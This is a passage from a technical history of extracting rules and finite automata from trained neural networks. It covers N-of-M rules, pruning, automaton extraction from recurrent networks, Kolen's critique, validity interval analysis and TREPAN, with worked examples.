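| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

The rule applies if the total is above 10. The ideal sequence, TTGAT, scores 20. TTTCC has only two of the ideal letters but passes with 12.5, while TTGGG has three and fails with 9. Biologists already used tables like this, called weight matrices, so they would have found the format familiar. They could also have disputed its content, since all four of the original rules for this site have a C in the fifth position, where this rule scores T highest. Another of the extracted rules still has the C.

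Even a rule without weights could be hard to read when its meaning was simple. One rule for the site at position −10 requires at least two matches to the sequence CAT across three positions. It also excludes A and G from the first position, C, G and T from the second, and C and G from the third. The second position must therefore be A, and only CAT, CAA and TAT satisfy the whole rule.

Towell and Shavlik called their promoter rules "somewhat murky" but far more comprehensible than the network, and hoped to find better ways of presenting them. Their version of subset search found 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the same task. Individually, these rules were often easier to read than N-of-M rules, but nobody could take in the whole set. The researchers based these judgments on counts and their own reading, not on a test with biologists.

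The most interesting result for biology was that the extracted rules did not use conformation. Another program, which revised the original rules directly without a network, also dropped it. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the letters outside the two contact sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis implied.

### Two assumptions about units

Subset search and the N-of-M method both assume that every unit is either nearly off or nearly on. The sums above depend on this, because they count each link as carrying either nothing or its full weight. If A and C were hidden units with activations of 0.7, they would supply 2 × 0.7 × 6.1 = 8.5, and Z would stay off. But under the rule "2 of A, C, F", both would count as on, and so would Z. Towell and Shavlik thought the assumption mild, because the experimenter can make the sigmoid steeper. The assumption would not suit networks that carry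 information in intermediate activations, such as the 1985 network with half-on units in its codes.

The N-of-M method also assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit unchanged. Otherwise a rule headed "minus-35 site" might describe something else. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found the meanings usually quite stable, though they knew Richard Sutton had argued that this need not be so. They also noted that if the original rules lack a concept the task requires, backpropagation will adapt an existing unit to cover the gap. The extracted rule will then carry the old name and mislead readers, who have no reason to doubt it.

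The second assumption restricted the method to networks built from rules, a limitation that Towell and Shavlik listed. Both of their real tasks involved DNA, where a partial match is often enough for the chemistry to work, so N-of-M rules may have suited these tasks unusually well.

### Weight templates

In 1994, Alexander and Mozer removed the need for starting rules. They compared a trained unit's weights with the ideal weights for every plausible N-of-M rule and chose the rule with the closest match. They called each set of ideal weights a template and took the idea from Clayton McMillan's work on RuleNet, a network designed to learn rules.

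Their inputs are −1 for false and +1 for true. The template for "n of m" gives each of the m inputs a weight of p, or −p if the condition is negated, and all other inputs a weight of 0. The bias is (1 + m − 2n)p. If exactly n of the m conditions are true, the weighted inputs add up to (2n − m)p, and the bias brings the total to p. With one fewer true condition, the total is −p. The total is therefore positive only when at least n conditions are true, as the rule requires.

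The value of p that brings the template closest to the actual weights w and bias b is

p = [ Σ|w| + (1 + m − 2n)b ] / [ m + (1 + m − 2n)² ]

where the sum covers the m chosen inputs. Suppose that a unit has weights of 3.2, 2.9, −3.0, 3.1 and 0.3 from A, B, C, D and E, and a bias of −2.8. For "3 of A, B, not C, D", the formula gives p = (12.2 + 2.8) / 5 = 3.0. The template is then 3, 3, −3, 3, 0 with a bias of −3, and its squared distance from the actual weights is 0.19. The next best candidate, "4 of A, B, not C, D, E", is at 8.79. A small p is a warning sign, because it means that the unit works in the middle of the sigmoid, where it is neither on nor off.

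A unit with ten inputs could express 393,660 different N-of-M rules, and one with 20 inputs more than 46 billion. Alexander proved that very few of them need checking. For a given m, the best template always uses the m largest weights with their existing signs, and the sign of the bias eliminates about half the values of n. This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for 20, and the count grows with the square of the number of inputs. A richer class of rules, which allows one N-of-M rule inside another, needs 150 templates for ten inputs and 1,250 for 20, and this count grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

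The method gave a neat answer to the second MONK's problem. One hidden unit represented "at least 2 of the six statements are true" and another "at least 3 of the six are true". The output required the first but not the second, so exactly two statements had to be true. Ordinary if-then rules would need 15 lines with six conditions each. For breast tumours, a typical rule classified a tumour as malignant if it met at least four of eight conditions in one list and three of six in another, with conditions such as a thickness above 3.

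Alexander and Mozer criticised Towell and Shavlik's method for its heavy computation, its reliance on the training examples, and rules that were often still sums of weighted terms. For promoters, their own method produced a single rule that required five matches from a list of 13 letters. The rule classified 87.6% of new sequences correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network it came from. They accepted that their rules were less exact and presented them as the closest symbolic description of a unit, for people who did not want a precise mathematical one.

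### Pruning the network and rounding its activations

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu, at the National University of Singapore, let each hidden unit have a few typical values, found from the data, instead of assuming that units are on or off. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) argued that people regarded networks as black boxes only because nobody had found a proper technique for explaining them. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) presented the method to database researchers and worked through an example in full.

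The example has 1,000 invented people with nine attributes, such as salary, commission, age and make of car. A person belongs to group A if one of these descriptions fits, and otherwise to group B:

- under 40, with a salary from 50,000 to 100,000
- 40 to 59, with a salary from 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary from 25,000 to 75,000

Lu and colleagues divided each numerical attribute into intervals and coded everything as 0s and 1s, which took 87 inputs including one for the bias. The network had four hidden units and two outputs. (They give the number of links as 386, but these figures make 356.)

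They trained it with a penalty on large weights, removed the links whose weights were too small to matter, retrained it, and repeated this while accuracy stayed above 90%. This left only 17 links, seven inputs and three hidden units.

Next they rounded the hidden activations, which in this network range from −1 to 1. The program goes through the training cases in order. It puts each activation into an existing cluster if one lies within a set distance, here 0.6, and otherwise starts a new one. It then replaces every activation with its cluster's average and checks whether the network is still accurate enough. If it isn't, the program tries again with a smaller distance. The first hidden unit ended up with the values −1, 0 and 1, the second with 0 and 1, and the third with −1, 0.24 and 1.

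Three hidden units with these values have only 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, so Lu and colleagues could list the network's output for every one. Five of the 18 led to group A, and three rules covered them:

- unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is −1
- unit 1 is −1, unit 2 is 1 and unit 3 is −1
- unit 1 is −1, unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is 0.24

The same procedure links the hidden units to the inputs. The second hidden unit has only two inputs left and is 0 when both are 0, which means that the salary is below 100,000 and the age is below 40. The third unit is −1 if, for example, the person has no commission. Substituting these conditions into the first rule gives "salary below 100,000, no commission and age below 40". Another substitution gives a rule that requires the person to be both under 40 and over 60, so the program can discard it.

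Four rules for group A remained, one of them redundant. Because people in these data have no commission exactly when they earn 75,000 or more, the four rules are equivalent to the three original descriptions. C4.5, the standard decision-tree program of the time, produced 18 rules from the same data, eight of them for group A, with boundaries such as a salary of 98,469.

The comparison favored the network more than it appears to. Lu and colleagues had divided salaries at every 25,000 and ages at every ten years, so all the true boundaries were among the few that the network could use, while C4.5 had to find them in the raw numbers. On a harder problem that also involved education, two of the network's five rules were always right, and the other three were right for between 78% and 94% of the people they selected. The network's rules used only the relevant attributes, though, while C4.5 also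 used the make of car.

The method depends on thorough pruning, because each extra link to a hidden unit doubles the number of input combinations to list. When a hidden unit still had too many links, Setiono trained a second, smaller network to predict which of the unit's rounded values each input would produce. He then pruned that network and extracted rules from it in the same way, and could repeat the process within it if necessary. Most of the problems did not require this, but a genetics problem with 60 attributes did.

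## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks, 1989 to 2000

If-then rules suit a network whose output depends only on its present input. A recurrent network's output also depends on its hidden state, which changes with every symbol it reads, so a rule has to include the state, as in "in state 3, on reading a 1, go to state 5". A complete set of such rules is a finite automaton. To extract one, a researcher must decide which of the network's continuously varying activations to treat as the same state.

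### Grammar nodes in the hidden layer

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained an Elman network on a small grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study how people learn artificial languages. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to end, choosing between two at each step, produces a string. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters may come next. The network had only three hidden units and learned to predict the next letter by training on 60,000 random strings.

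Cleeremans and colleagues counted a letter as predicted if its output unit was above 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter in it. Of 70,000 random strings, the network accepted the 0.3% that were grammatical and rejected the rest. It also predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had more than 30.

A cluster analysis grouped the hidden activations by node, regardless of which letter had just arrived. Within each cluster, the activations divided further by the path that had led to the node, which an automaton does not record. With more hidden units than it needed, the network could pass the same tests without forming clusters that matched the nodes.

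The extra information could be useful. A network with 15 hidden units learned a version of the grammar that limited strings to eight letters. After TSSXXV it predicted either of two letters, but after TSSSXXV, one letter longer, it predicted only the letter that could still finish the string within eight letters. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) titled their paper *Graded State Machines*, their name for such networks, whose states differ by degrees.

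### From activations to an automaton

The cluster tree resembled an automaton, but nobody could run it on a new string. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata that could classify strings by themselves. Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s and gave a verdict only at the end, through one of the hidden units, the response unit. With S for the activations of the hidden units, I for the input units and g for the sigmoid, the network follows the equation

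Sᵢ(t + 1) = g( Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t) )

where the sum covers every pair of a hidden unit j and an input unit k. Each weight multiplies a product of two activations, so the network is called second-order. Only one input unit is on at a time, so in effect each symbol has its own table of weights, which turns the present state into the next one. An automaton likewise has a separate list for each symbol, showing where each state leads.

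Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the extraction in detail:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of activations into q^N cells.
2. Set the units to the values they had at the start of every training string. The cell that contains these values becomes the start state.
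3. Feed in each symbol from there and record which cell the network reaches. A new cell becomes a new state.
4. Do the same from every new state, using the activations with which the network first reached that cell. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol.
5. Mark a state as accepting if its response unit is above 0.5.
6. Minimise the automaton by merging states that lead to the same verdicts whatever symbols follow.

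Eight units with q = 3 give 6,561 cells, but the search visits only those it can reach from the start state.

### A worked case

Suppose that a network has two hidden units, a response unit R and a memory unit M, each with a bias of −5. (The equation above has no biases, but some later second-order networks had them.) The weights, all 0 or 10, give these updates:

- on reading a 0, the new R is g(10M − 5) and the new M is g(−5)
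- on reading a 1, the new R and the new M are both g(10R − 5)

Both units start at 0.6. With q = 3, an activation is low (below 0.33), middle or high (above 0.67). The search finds four states:

| State | Cell (R, M) | First activations | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | middle, middle | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.01: state 2 | 0.73, 0.73: state 3 |
| 2 | high, low | 0.73, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01: state 4 | 0.91, 0.91: state 3 |
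| 3 | high, high | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.01: state 2 | 0.91, 0.91: state 3 |
| 4 | low, low | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01: state 4 | 0.01, 0.01: state 4 |

States 1, 2 and 3 accept and state 4 rejects. Minimisation starts with the accepting states in one group and state 4 in another, then splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. On a 0, state 2 leads to the rejecting state but states 1 and 3 do not, so state 2 gets its own group. States 1 and 3 lead to the same states on both symbols, so they merge.

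The three remaining states mean "the last symbol was not a 0", "the last symbol was a 0" and "there have been two 0s in a row". The network therefore accepts exactly the strings that do not contain 00. With q = 2, the start state and state 3 share a cell, and the search finds the three-state automaton without any merging.

### Choosing among several automata

The extracted automaton can depend on q, the number of intervals into which each neuron's range of activation is divided. In a conference paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles and colleagues used a program to generate a random grammar, which they did not look at. The smallest automaton for this grammar had ten states. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings from the program, and three networks learned them. Extraction with different values of q gave many automata, most of them very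 large and no two alike. But the same ten-state automaton came from two of the networks, and from one of these at three values of q. They guessed that it represented the unknown grammar, and confirmed this by checking it against the program.

They also extracted automata from a network at intervals while it learned to reject strings containing 000. For every q they tried, the number of states rose, then fell and settled at the correct four.

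Omlin and Giles later replaced the search for recurring automata with a simpler rule: try q = 2, then 3, and so on, and keep the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. In their experiments it was always also the smallest such automaton. They tested the rule on another ten-state grammar, with 25 networks for each size of training set. These are the average error rates on new strings:

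| Training strings | Length up to 15: chosen automaton | Length up to 15: other consistent automata | Length 1,000: chosen automaton | Length 1,000: other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 3.21% | 4.93% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | 39.53% | 38.54% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Omlin and Giles suspected that the larger automata overfitted the training strings. The rule can't help if the network has learned little, as the last row shows. The chosen automata often made fewer errors than the networks they came from. Giles was still studying extraction from second-order networks 25 years later, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), written with Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

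### Fitting the states to the network

Equal intervals are set without regard to where the activations lie, so a boundary may split a cluster. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, placed the boundaries between the peaks in each unit's activations and then corrected them. They moved or removed a boundary to merge two states if the same state and symbol led to both, and added or moved one to split a state that accepted some strings and rejected others. They noted that if no set of boundaries worked, the network might have no finite-state interpretation. In practice they used an approximation that treated activations within a set distance of each other as one state.

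They used seven small languages that Masaru Tomita had chosen as tests in 1982. One consists of all strings made up only of 1s. Every network that classified all strings of up to ten symbols correctly yielded a correct automaton. One network for the language of 1s made no mistakes on strings of up to 15 symbols, but it rejected a string of 100 ones because its hidden units began to oscillate after about 30 symbols. The automaton extracted from it accepts any number of 1s, as the language requires, and so does not describe the network accurately.

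Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, built the clustering into training. They assumed that the task needs a limited number of true states and that inaccurate weights blur them. Their network, DOLCE, keeps a set of centres c, one for each supposed state. After every symbol it replaces the hidden vector h with a weighted average of the centres. If all the centres have the same spread σ, the weight of centre i is proportional to

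aᵢ · e^(−|h − cᵢ|² / 2σ²)

where aᵢ is the estimated share of the time that the network spends in state i.

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, with two equally common centres at 0.2 and 0.8. If σ is 0.2, an activation of 0.6 belongs to the upper centre with a probability of 0.82, so DOLCE moves it to 0.69. If σ is 0.1, the probability is 0.998 and the activation moves to 0.80. DOLCE reduces σ as the training error falls, so the states are vague early in training and nearly discrete at the end. The change is gradual because backpropagation works only if small changes in the weights have small effects. Training starts with more centres than the task should need, and a penalty removes the extra ones.

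Das and Mozer tested DOLCE on Tomita's languages, with 3,000 new strings for each language and ten networks per method. DOLCE made fewer errors than a network without clustering, a network that rounded its activations during training, and a network whose states were clustered only after training. A fully trained DOLCE network moves between a limited number of points, so extracting its automaton requires little interpretation. The method does not help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

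### Kolen's objection

In 1993 John Kolen, at Ohio State University, argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted automata could be illusions. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods instead group activations that are currently close together. Kolen pointed out that in some systems nearby points move apart exponentially, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions, so activations grouped as one state could later lead to different outputs.

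One of his examples is the formula x → 4x(1 − x). Suppose that the output is A when x is below 0.5 and B when it is above:

| Step | Starting from 0.30 | Starting from 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 (A) | 0.310 (A) |
| 1 | 0.840 (B) | 0.856 (B) |
| 2 | 0.538 (B) | 0.494 (A) |

If the cells are 0.1 wide, both sequences start in the same cell and move to the same second cell, but then their outputs differ. Giles's method continues only from the activations that first reached a cell, so it would record one continuation and miss the other. Smaller cells postpone the problem, since halving the distance between the two starting points delays the split by about one step on average.

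Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden units and no input. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of one another. Their outputs first differed at step 7, and by step 50 the points had spread over the network's whole range.

Kolen's other argument uses a point on a rotating wheel. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the point is on the right or the left. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. If the wheel can turn at any speed, the runs can be any length, and no finite automaton can check that they match. That takes a context-free grammar, which is the next most powerful class. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, a context-free grammar is not enough either. The wheel is the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the apparent complexity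 comes from the measurement.

This example is weaker than the first. The language requires unlimited counting only because Kolen collected the runs from wheels turning at many speeds. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run, and a finite automaton can recognize them all. A trained network is more like the single wheel because its weights are fixed.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants an automaton and throws the network away, because the automaton then only has to describe the language correctly. But he doubted that this was a good use of networks, because tractable algorithms for learning such languages already existed. Dana Angluin's algorithm, which he cited, can query any string, whereas Giles's networks had to learn from a given sample, which is a much harder problem. Omlin and Giles wrote that recurrent networks were not evidently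 the best tool for the task, and presented grammars as a good test bed for studying networks. Baron was more hopeful, and thought networks might solve the problem of inferring grammars.

### When a network does implement an automaton

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its activations to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. The theorem applies to networks that perform the computation robustly, that is, correctly despite small disturbances. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on networks and automata, explains that each state of the automaton then has its own, non-overlapping region of activations. It also lists conditions for a network to behave as a finite-state machine, mainly that each input symbol must move every point in a state's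 region into the region of the correct next state.

The worked case meets this condition with the following regions:

| Region | R | M | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last symbol not a 0 | at least 0.6 | at least 0.6 | R at least 0.73, M 0.01 | both at least 0.73 |
| Last symbol a 0 | at least 0.6 | at most 0.1 | R at most 0.02, M 0.01 | both at least 0.73 |
| Two 0s in a row | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 | R at most 0.02, M 0.01 | both at most 0.02 |

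Every entry in the last two columns lies inside the correct region, so the network follows the automaton on strings of any length. Nearby points may still move apart within a region, but they can't end up in different regions, so Kolen's objection does not apply to such a network.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to build a network of this kind for any automaton. Each state has its own unit. For a transition from state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i is +H, and the weight from unit j to itself is −H, which switches it off. (If the automaton stays in the same state, that weight is +H instead.) All biases are −H/2. A unit that has to preserve a value x through a long string then repeatedly applies

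x → g(Hx − H/2)

If H is 4 or less, x drifts towards 0.5 from any starting point. If H is larger, x settles at a high value or a low one, depending on which side of 0.5 it started.

The worked example applies the same formula with H = 10. With weights of 3 and biases of −1.5, the response unit would end within 0.001 of 0.5 after twenty 1s, whether or not a 00 had come before them. It would still be on the correct side of 0.5, but a tiny disturbance could push it to the other side. Omlin and Giles attributed the errors of trained networks on long strings to this kind of instability. They encoded a random automaton with 100 states in a network and tested the network on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H exceeded 6.3.

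These results establish that sigmoid networks can implement automata reliably. Whether a particular trained network does so is a separate matter, and Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test for it. They extracted the automaton twice, with each hidden unit's range divided into 200 parts and then into 500. If the network implements a finite automaton, the number of states should stop growing as the grid becomes finer. They trained a network with two hidden units on each of Tomita's languages:

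| Language | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | Tomita's smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 sweeps | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 sweeps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 sweeps | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 sweeps | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Every network had learned its training strings by the stage shown, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 did not become finite-state even after 10,000 sweeps. The change could be sudden. Between sweeps 371 and 372, the weights of the fourth network moved by only 0.004 in total, and its automaton shrank from 2,564 states to 4.

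Blair and Pollack called this strong evidence but not proof, since any grid is finite. The training sets were also small, and many languages fit a small set of strings. Even so, three of the seven networks had no exact automaton to extract, so the danger Kolen described was real. An extracted automaton needs this kind of check before anyone uses it to explain a network.

### Word categories from a school reader

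Natural language has no known automaton to compare an extracted one with. Schellhammer and colleagues replaced the words of a primary-school reading book with ten categories, such as noun, verb and end of sentence, which gave a sequence of 643 items. They trained an Elman network with nine hidden units to predict the next category.

They sorted its hidden vectors into k groups with k-means clustering. This method starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group became a state. If the same state and input led to several states, they kept only the most frequent transition. This guarantees a deterministic automaton but removes the conflicts that would show that a cluster is not a true state. If the automaton met an input for which it had no transition, it predicted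 a noun and jumped to a fixed "rescue" state.

For comparison, they built models that predict the next category from the last few. A trigram model, for example, uses the last two.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Bigram | 48% |
| Automaton with 8 states | 54% |
| Automaton with 18 states | 60% |
| Trigram | 62% |
| Elman network | 69% |
| 4-gram | 72% |
| 5-gram | 76% |

The researchers computed all these scores on the text they had used to train or build the models. This favours the longer n-grams, which can memorise much of such a short text, and does not show how well any of the models would do on new sentences.

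The automaton scored nine percentage points below the network and slightly below the trigram model, which had only 42 rules to the automaton's 62. Schellhammer and colleagues claimed only that the automaton was easier to understand. The eight-state version gives this claim some support, because three of its states follow a noun and differ in how far into the sentence the noun typically comes. A trigram table cannot directly show position. But they did not test this on readers or report the automaton's fidelity to the network.

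### Wermter's comparison

Wermter applied five techniques to one recurrent network, a small version of the networks in his speech system. It had seven input units for word types, three hidden units and three output units, which assigned each word to a noun group, verb group or prepositional group. In "I thought in the next week", for example, the last four words form a prepositional group. The data were 15 sentences with 76 words in total.

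He began by tracking the error on each word during training. After 100 training steps the network put every word in a noun group, the most common kind. After 600 it also recognised verb groups, and after 3,000 it misclassified only three words, all in prepositional groups. It learned these last because placing "week" in the same group as "in" requires memory of earlier words. After 150,000 steps it made no mistakes.

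A Hinton diagram of the final weights showed that each hidden unit mattered most for one kind of group but also contributed to the others. Clustering and PCA both separated the three kinds of group. The word "the" appeared twice in the cluster tree, once with the noun groups and once with the prepositional groups.

The fifth technique produced a transducer, an automaton that gives an output for every symbol instead of only accepting or rejecting the whole string. Wermter rounded each of the three hidden activations to 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 states and amounts to Giles's method with q = 2. He then recorded the transitions as the network read the training sentences. For "That is the Thursday after Easter", the transducer follows six transitions and labels "That" as a noun group, "is" as a verb group, "the Thursday" as a noun group and "after Easter" as a prepositional group. Transitions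 into state 100 mostly produce prepositional groups, and those into 010 and 000 mostly produce verb groups.

Wermter considered clustering, PCA and the weights too static and low-level. He rated the techniques low, medium or high on eight qualities. He rated the transducer high for understanding, ease of interpretation and support of recurrent networks, and medium for computational effort and for how easily it could be applied to other kinds of network.

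His comparison supports part of this verdict, because the transducer shows how the network gets from one word to the next and a Hinton diagram or a cluster tree does not. But PCA is static only in the way he used it. He plotted the hidden states as separate points, whereas Elman had joined them in order and followed a sentence through its relative clauses. The network was also an easy case for a transducer, because rounding 70 hidden units to 0 or 1 would allow more than 10²¹ states.

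The ratings are Wermter's own judgments, and he proposed two of the five techniques. His diagram of the transducer has about three dozen labelled transitions for 76 words of data, so it is not much shorter than the sentences. He did not minimise the transducer, although eight states may be more than the task needs. In both of his example sentences, it is enough to remember whether a preposition has opened the current phrase. He also did not report the transducer's fidelity to the network, though his full collection of 2,355 words could have supplied new sentences for the test.

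## Questioning the network as a whole, 1990 to 1998

Turning each unit into a rule makes sense only if the unit stands for something, which is often not the case in a distributed representation. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, points out that trained networks often use many hidden units to encode a few features, so a rule for one unit describes only a fragment of a feature. The number of rules also grows with the size of the network, even if the function it computes is no more complicated.

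Towell and Shavlik, and Setiono and Liu, had built or trained networks in ways that made rules easier to extract. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun objected that this would exclude most existing networks, whose builders had given little thought to extraction. He also argued that it would discourage distributed representations, which many researchers credited with networks' ability to generalise. Thrun and others looked instead for rules that connect a network's inputs directly to its output. Surveys call this approach "pedagogical" and the unit-by-unit approach "decompositional".

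### Growing a box around an example

Saito and Nakano had already tested rules on a whole network in 1988. They switched on the inputs a rule required, left the rest off, and checked that the network's output was positive. Then they also switched on the inputs the rule excluded and checked that the output became negative. Craven shows that this test can accept an incomplete rule. If the true rule is "A, but not B, C or D" and the search allows only two exclusions, the test can accept "A, but not B or C", which can give the wrong answer when D is on.

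In 1990 they published a method for numerical inputs. Baron gives its steps:

1. Pick a positive training example that no rule covers yet.
2. Vary one input at a time, keeping the others at the example's values, to find the range over which the network's answer stays positive.
3. Join these ranges with "and", which gives a box around the example.
4. If the box contains negative examples, grow a box around each of them in the same way and subtract it.
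5. Repeat until the rules cover every positive example, and join them with "or".

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and classifies a case as positive when x + y is at most 1, so the positive cases fill a triangle. The method starts from the example (0.3, 0.2). The output stays positive for x up to 0.8 when y is fixed at 0.2, and for y up to 0.7 when x is fixed at 0.3. The first box is therefore "x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.7".

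This box is too big because the method never changed both inputs together. If the data include the negative example (0.7, 0.6), its box is "x > 0.4 and y > 0.3", and subtracting that from the first box leaves an L-shaped region. The region still wrongly includes (0.39, 0.69) and now wrongly excludes (0.5, 0.4). A later pass can recover (0.5, 0.4) if it is near a training example. But boxes can only approximate a slanted boundary, and the method does not detect errors where it has no examples.

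### Proving a rule

Thrun wanted rules that provably hold for the network. His method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit a range of possible activations. To prove that the network answers yes for every input within given ranges, the method starts from the assumption that it answers no for at least one of them and checks for a contradiction.

The forward phase finds the lowest and highest total each unit can receive, given the ranges in the layer before it. The backward phase finds which activations in the earlier layer are compatible with the ranges in the later one. Both phases use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. The sigmoid is not linear, so the method first converts each limit on a unit's activation into a limit on its total. The ranges can only shrink, and if no value remains for some unit, the assumption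 was false and the rule is proved.

The XOR network of 1985 can serve as an example. With h for the activation of its hidden unit, the totals are:

hidden unit: 2.2 − 6.4(x₁ + x₂)

output unit: 6.3 − 4.2(x₁ + x₂) − 9.4h

The rule to prove is "if x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at most 0.2, the output is above 0.5". The method assumes the opposite, which means an output total of 0 or less.

- **Forward:** x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.2. The hidden total is at most −1.64, so h is at most 0.1625. The output total could be as low as 6.3 − 5.04 − 1.53 = −0.27, so there is no contradiction yet.
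- **Backward:** An output total of 0 or less requires 4.2(x₁ + x₂) + 9.4h ≥ 6.3. Even with h at 0.1625, x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1.136, so x₁ is at least 0.936 and x₂ at least 0.136. Even with x₁ + x₂ at 1.2, h must be at least 0.13.
- **Forward again:** With the new ranges, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.072. The hidden total is then at most −4.66, so h is at most 0.01. But h must also be at least 0.13, which is impossible.

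The rule therefore holds for every point in the box, although nobody could test them all. The first pass failed because it combined the largest x₁ + x₂ with the largest h, even though h is largest when x₁ + x₂ is smallest. Gallant's similar test propagated ranges only forward, so it would not have confirmed this rule.

Thrun's method can also miss valid rules. It treats each layer of weights separately and passes only ranges between them, so it may allow combinations of hidden activations that no input can produce. A rule may therefore be true even if the method finds no contradiction. Refuting the rule requires a counterexample from the box, or a proof that the network always gives the opposite answer in some part of the box.

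### Safe positions for a robot arm

Thrun looked for rules worth proving by starting from a single case and enlarging the box around it in small steps for as long as the proof succeeded. He tried this on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a Mitsubishi robot arm's tip from its joint angles. Some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table, and the rules had to separate these from the safe ones.

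One run started with joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°. Eight of the ten bounds turned out to be unnecessary, which left "if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, then safe". This rule alone covered 17.1% of all configurations, but most rules covered far less:

| Rules extracted | Configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

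(Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough for half of the configurations, which does not fit these figures.) The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so the boxes near it keep getting smaller and never fill the space. *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes the method's rules as numerous and too specific, and raises the question of whether anyone has used it much.

The proofs apply to the network rather than the arm, so if the network wrongly predicts that a position is safe, a proved rule repeats the mistake. Thrun also doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules, and suggested that networks may be "their own best description".

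### From searching to asking

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a problem of learning the network's behaviour rather than as a search problem. Labelled examples are usually scarce, but a trained network can label as many new cases as the researcher generates.

Dana Angluin had studied learning from queries in her 1988 paper *Queries and Concept Learning*. A membership query is about one case, such as whether a particular poker hand beats another, while a subset query is about a whole region, such as whether every hand with three aces beats every hand with a pair.

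The 1994 method used subset queries to check its rules, and Craven and Shavlik found it more efficient than conventional searches. But answering a subset query about a network with hidden units requires a proof like Thrun's, and it was hard to find cases that no rule covered yet. Their next program, TREPAN ("trees parroting networks"), avoids both problems by using only membership queries and producing a decision tree, which covers every possible case.

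### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then grows the tree one test at a time, always at the leaf with the highest value of

f = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is how often the leaf gives them the network's answer. A leaf with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02. One with 10% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.70 scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

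Each test is an N-of-M condition. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes, then tries adding others. With each addition it can keep N the same or raise it by one, so "1 of A" can become "1 of A, B" or "2 of A, B". TREPAN builds these tests from the network's answers, whereas Towell and Shavlik had extracted N-of-M rules from the weights.

An ordinary decision-tree program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 303 heart patients, with about 273 used for training in each run. After three even splits, only about 34 would be left for choosing the next test. TREPAN requires at least 1,000 cases for every test, so it would generate about 966 more. It draws each new patient's features at random according to the values in the training data, subject to the tests higher up in the tree. The network then labels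 the patient.

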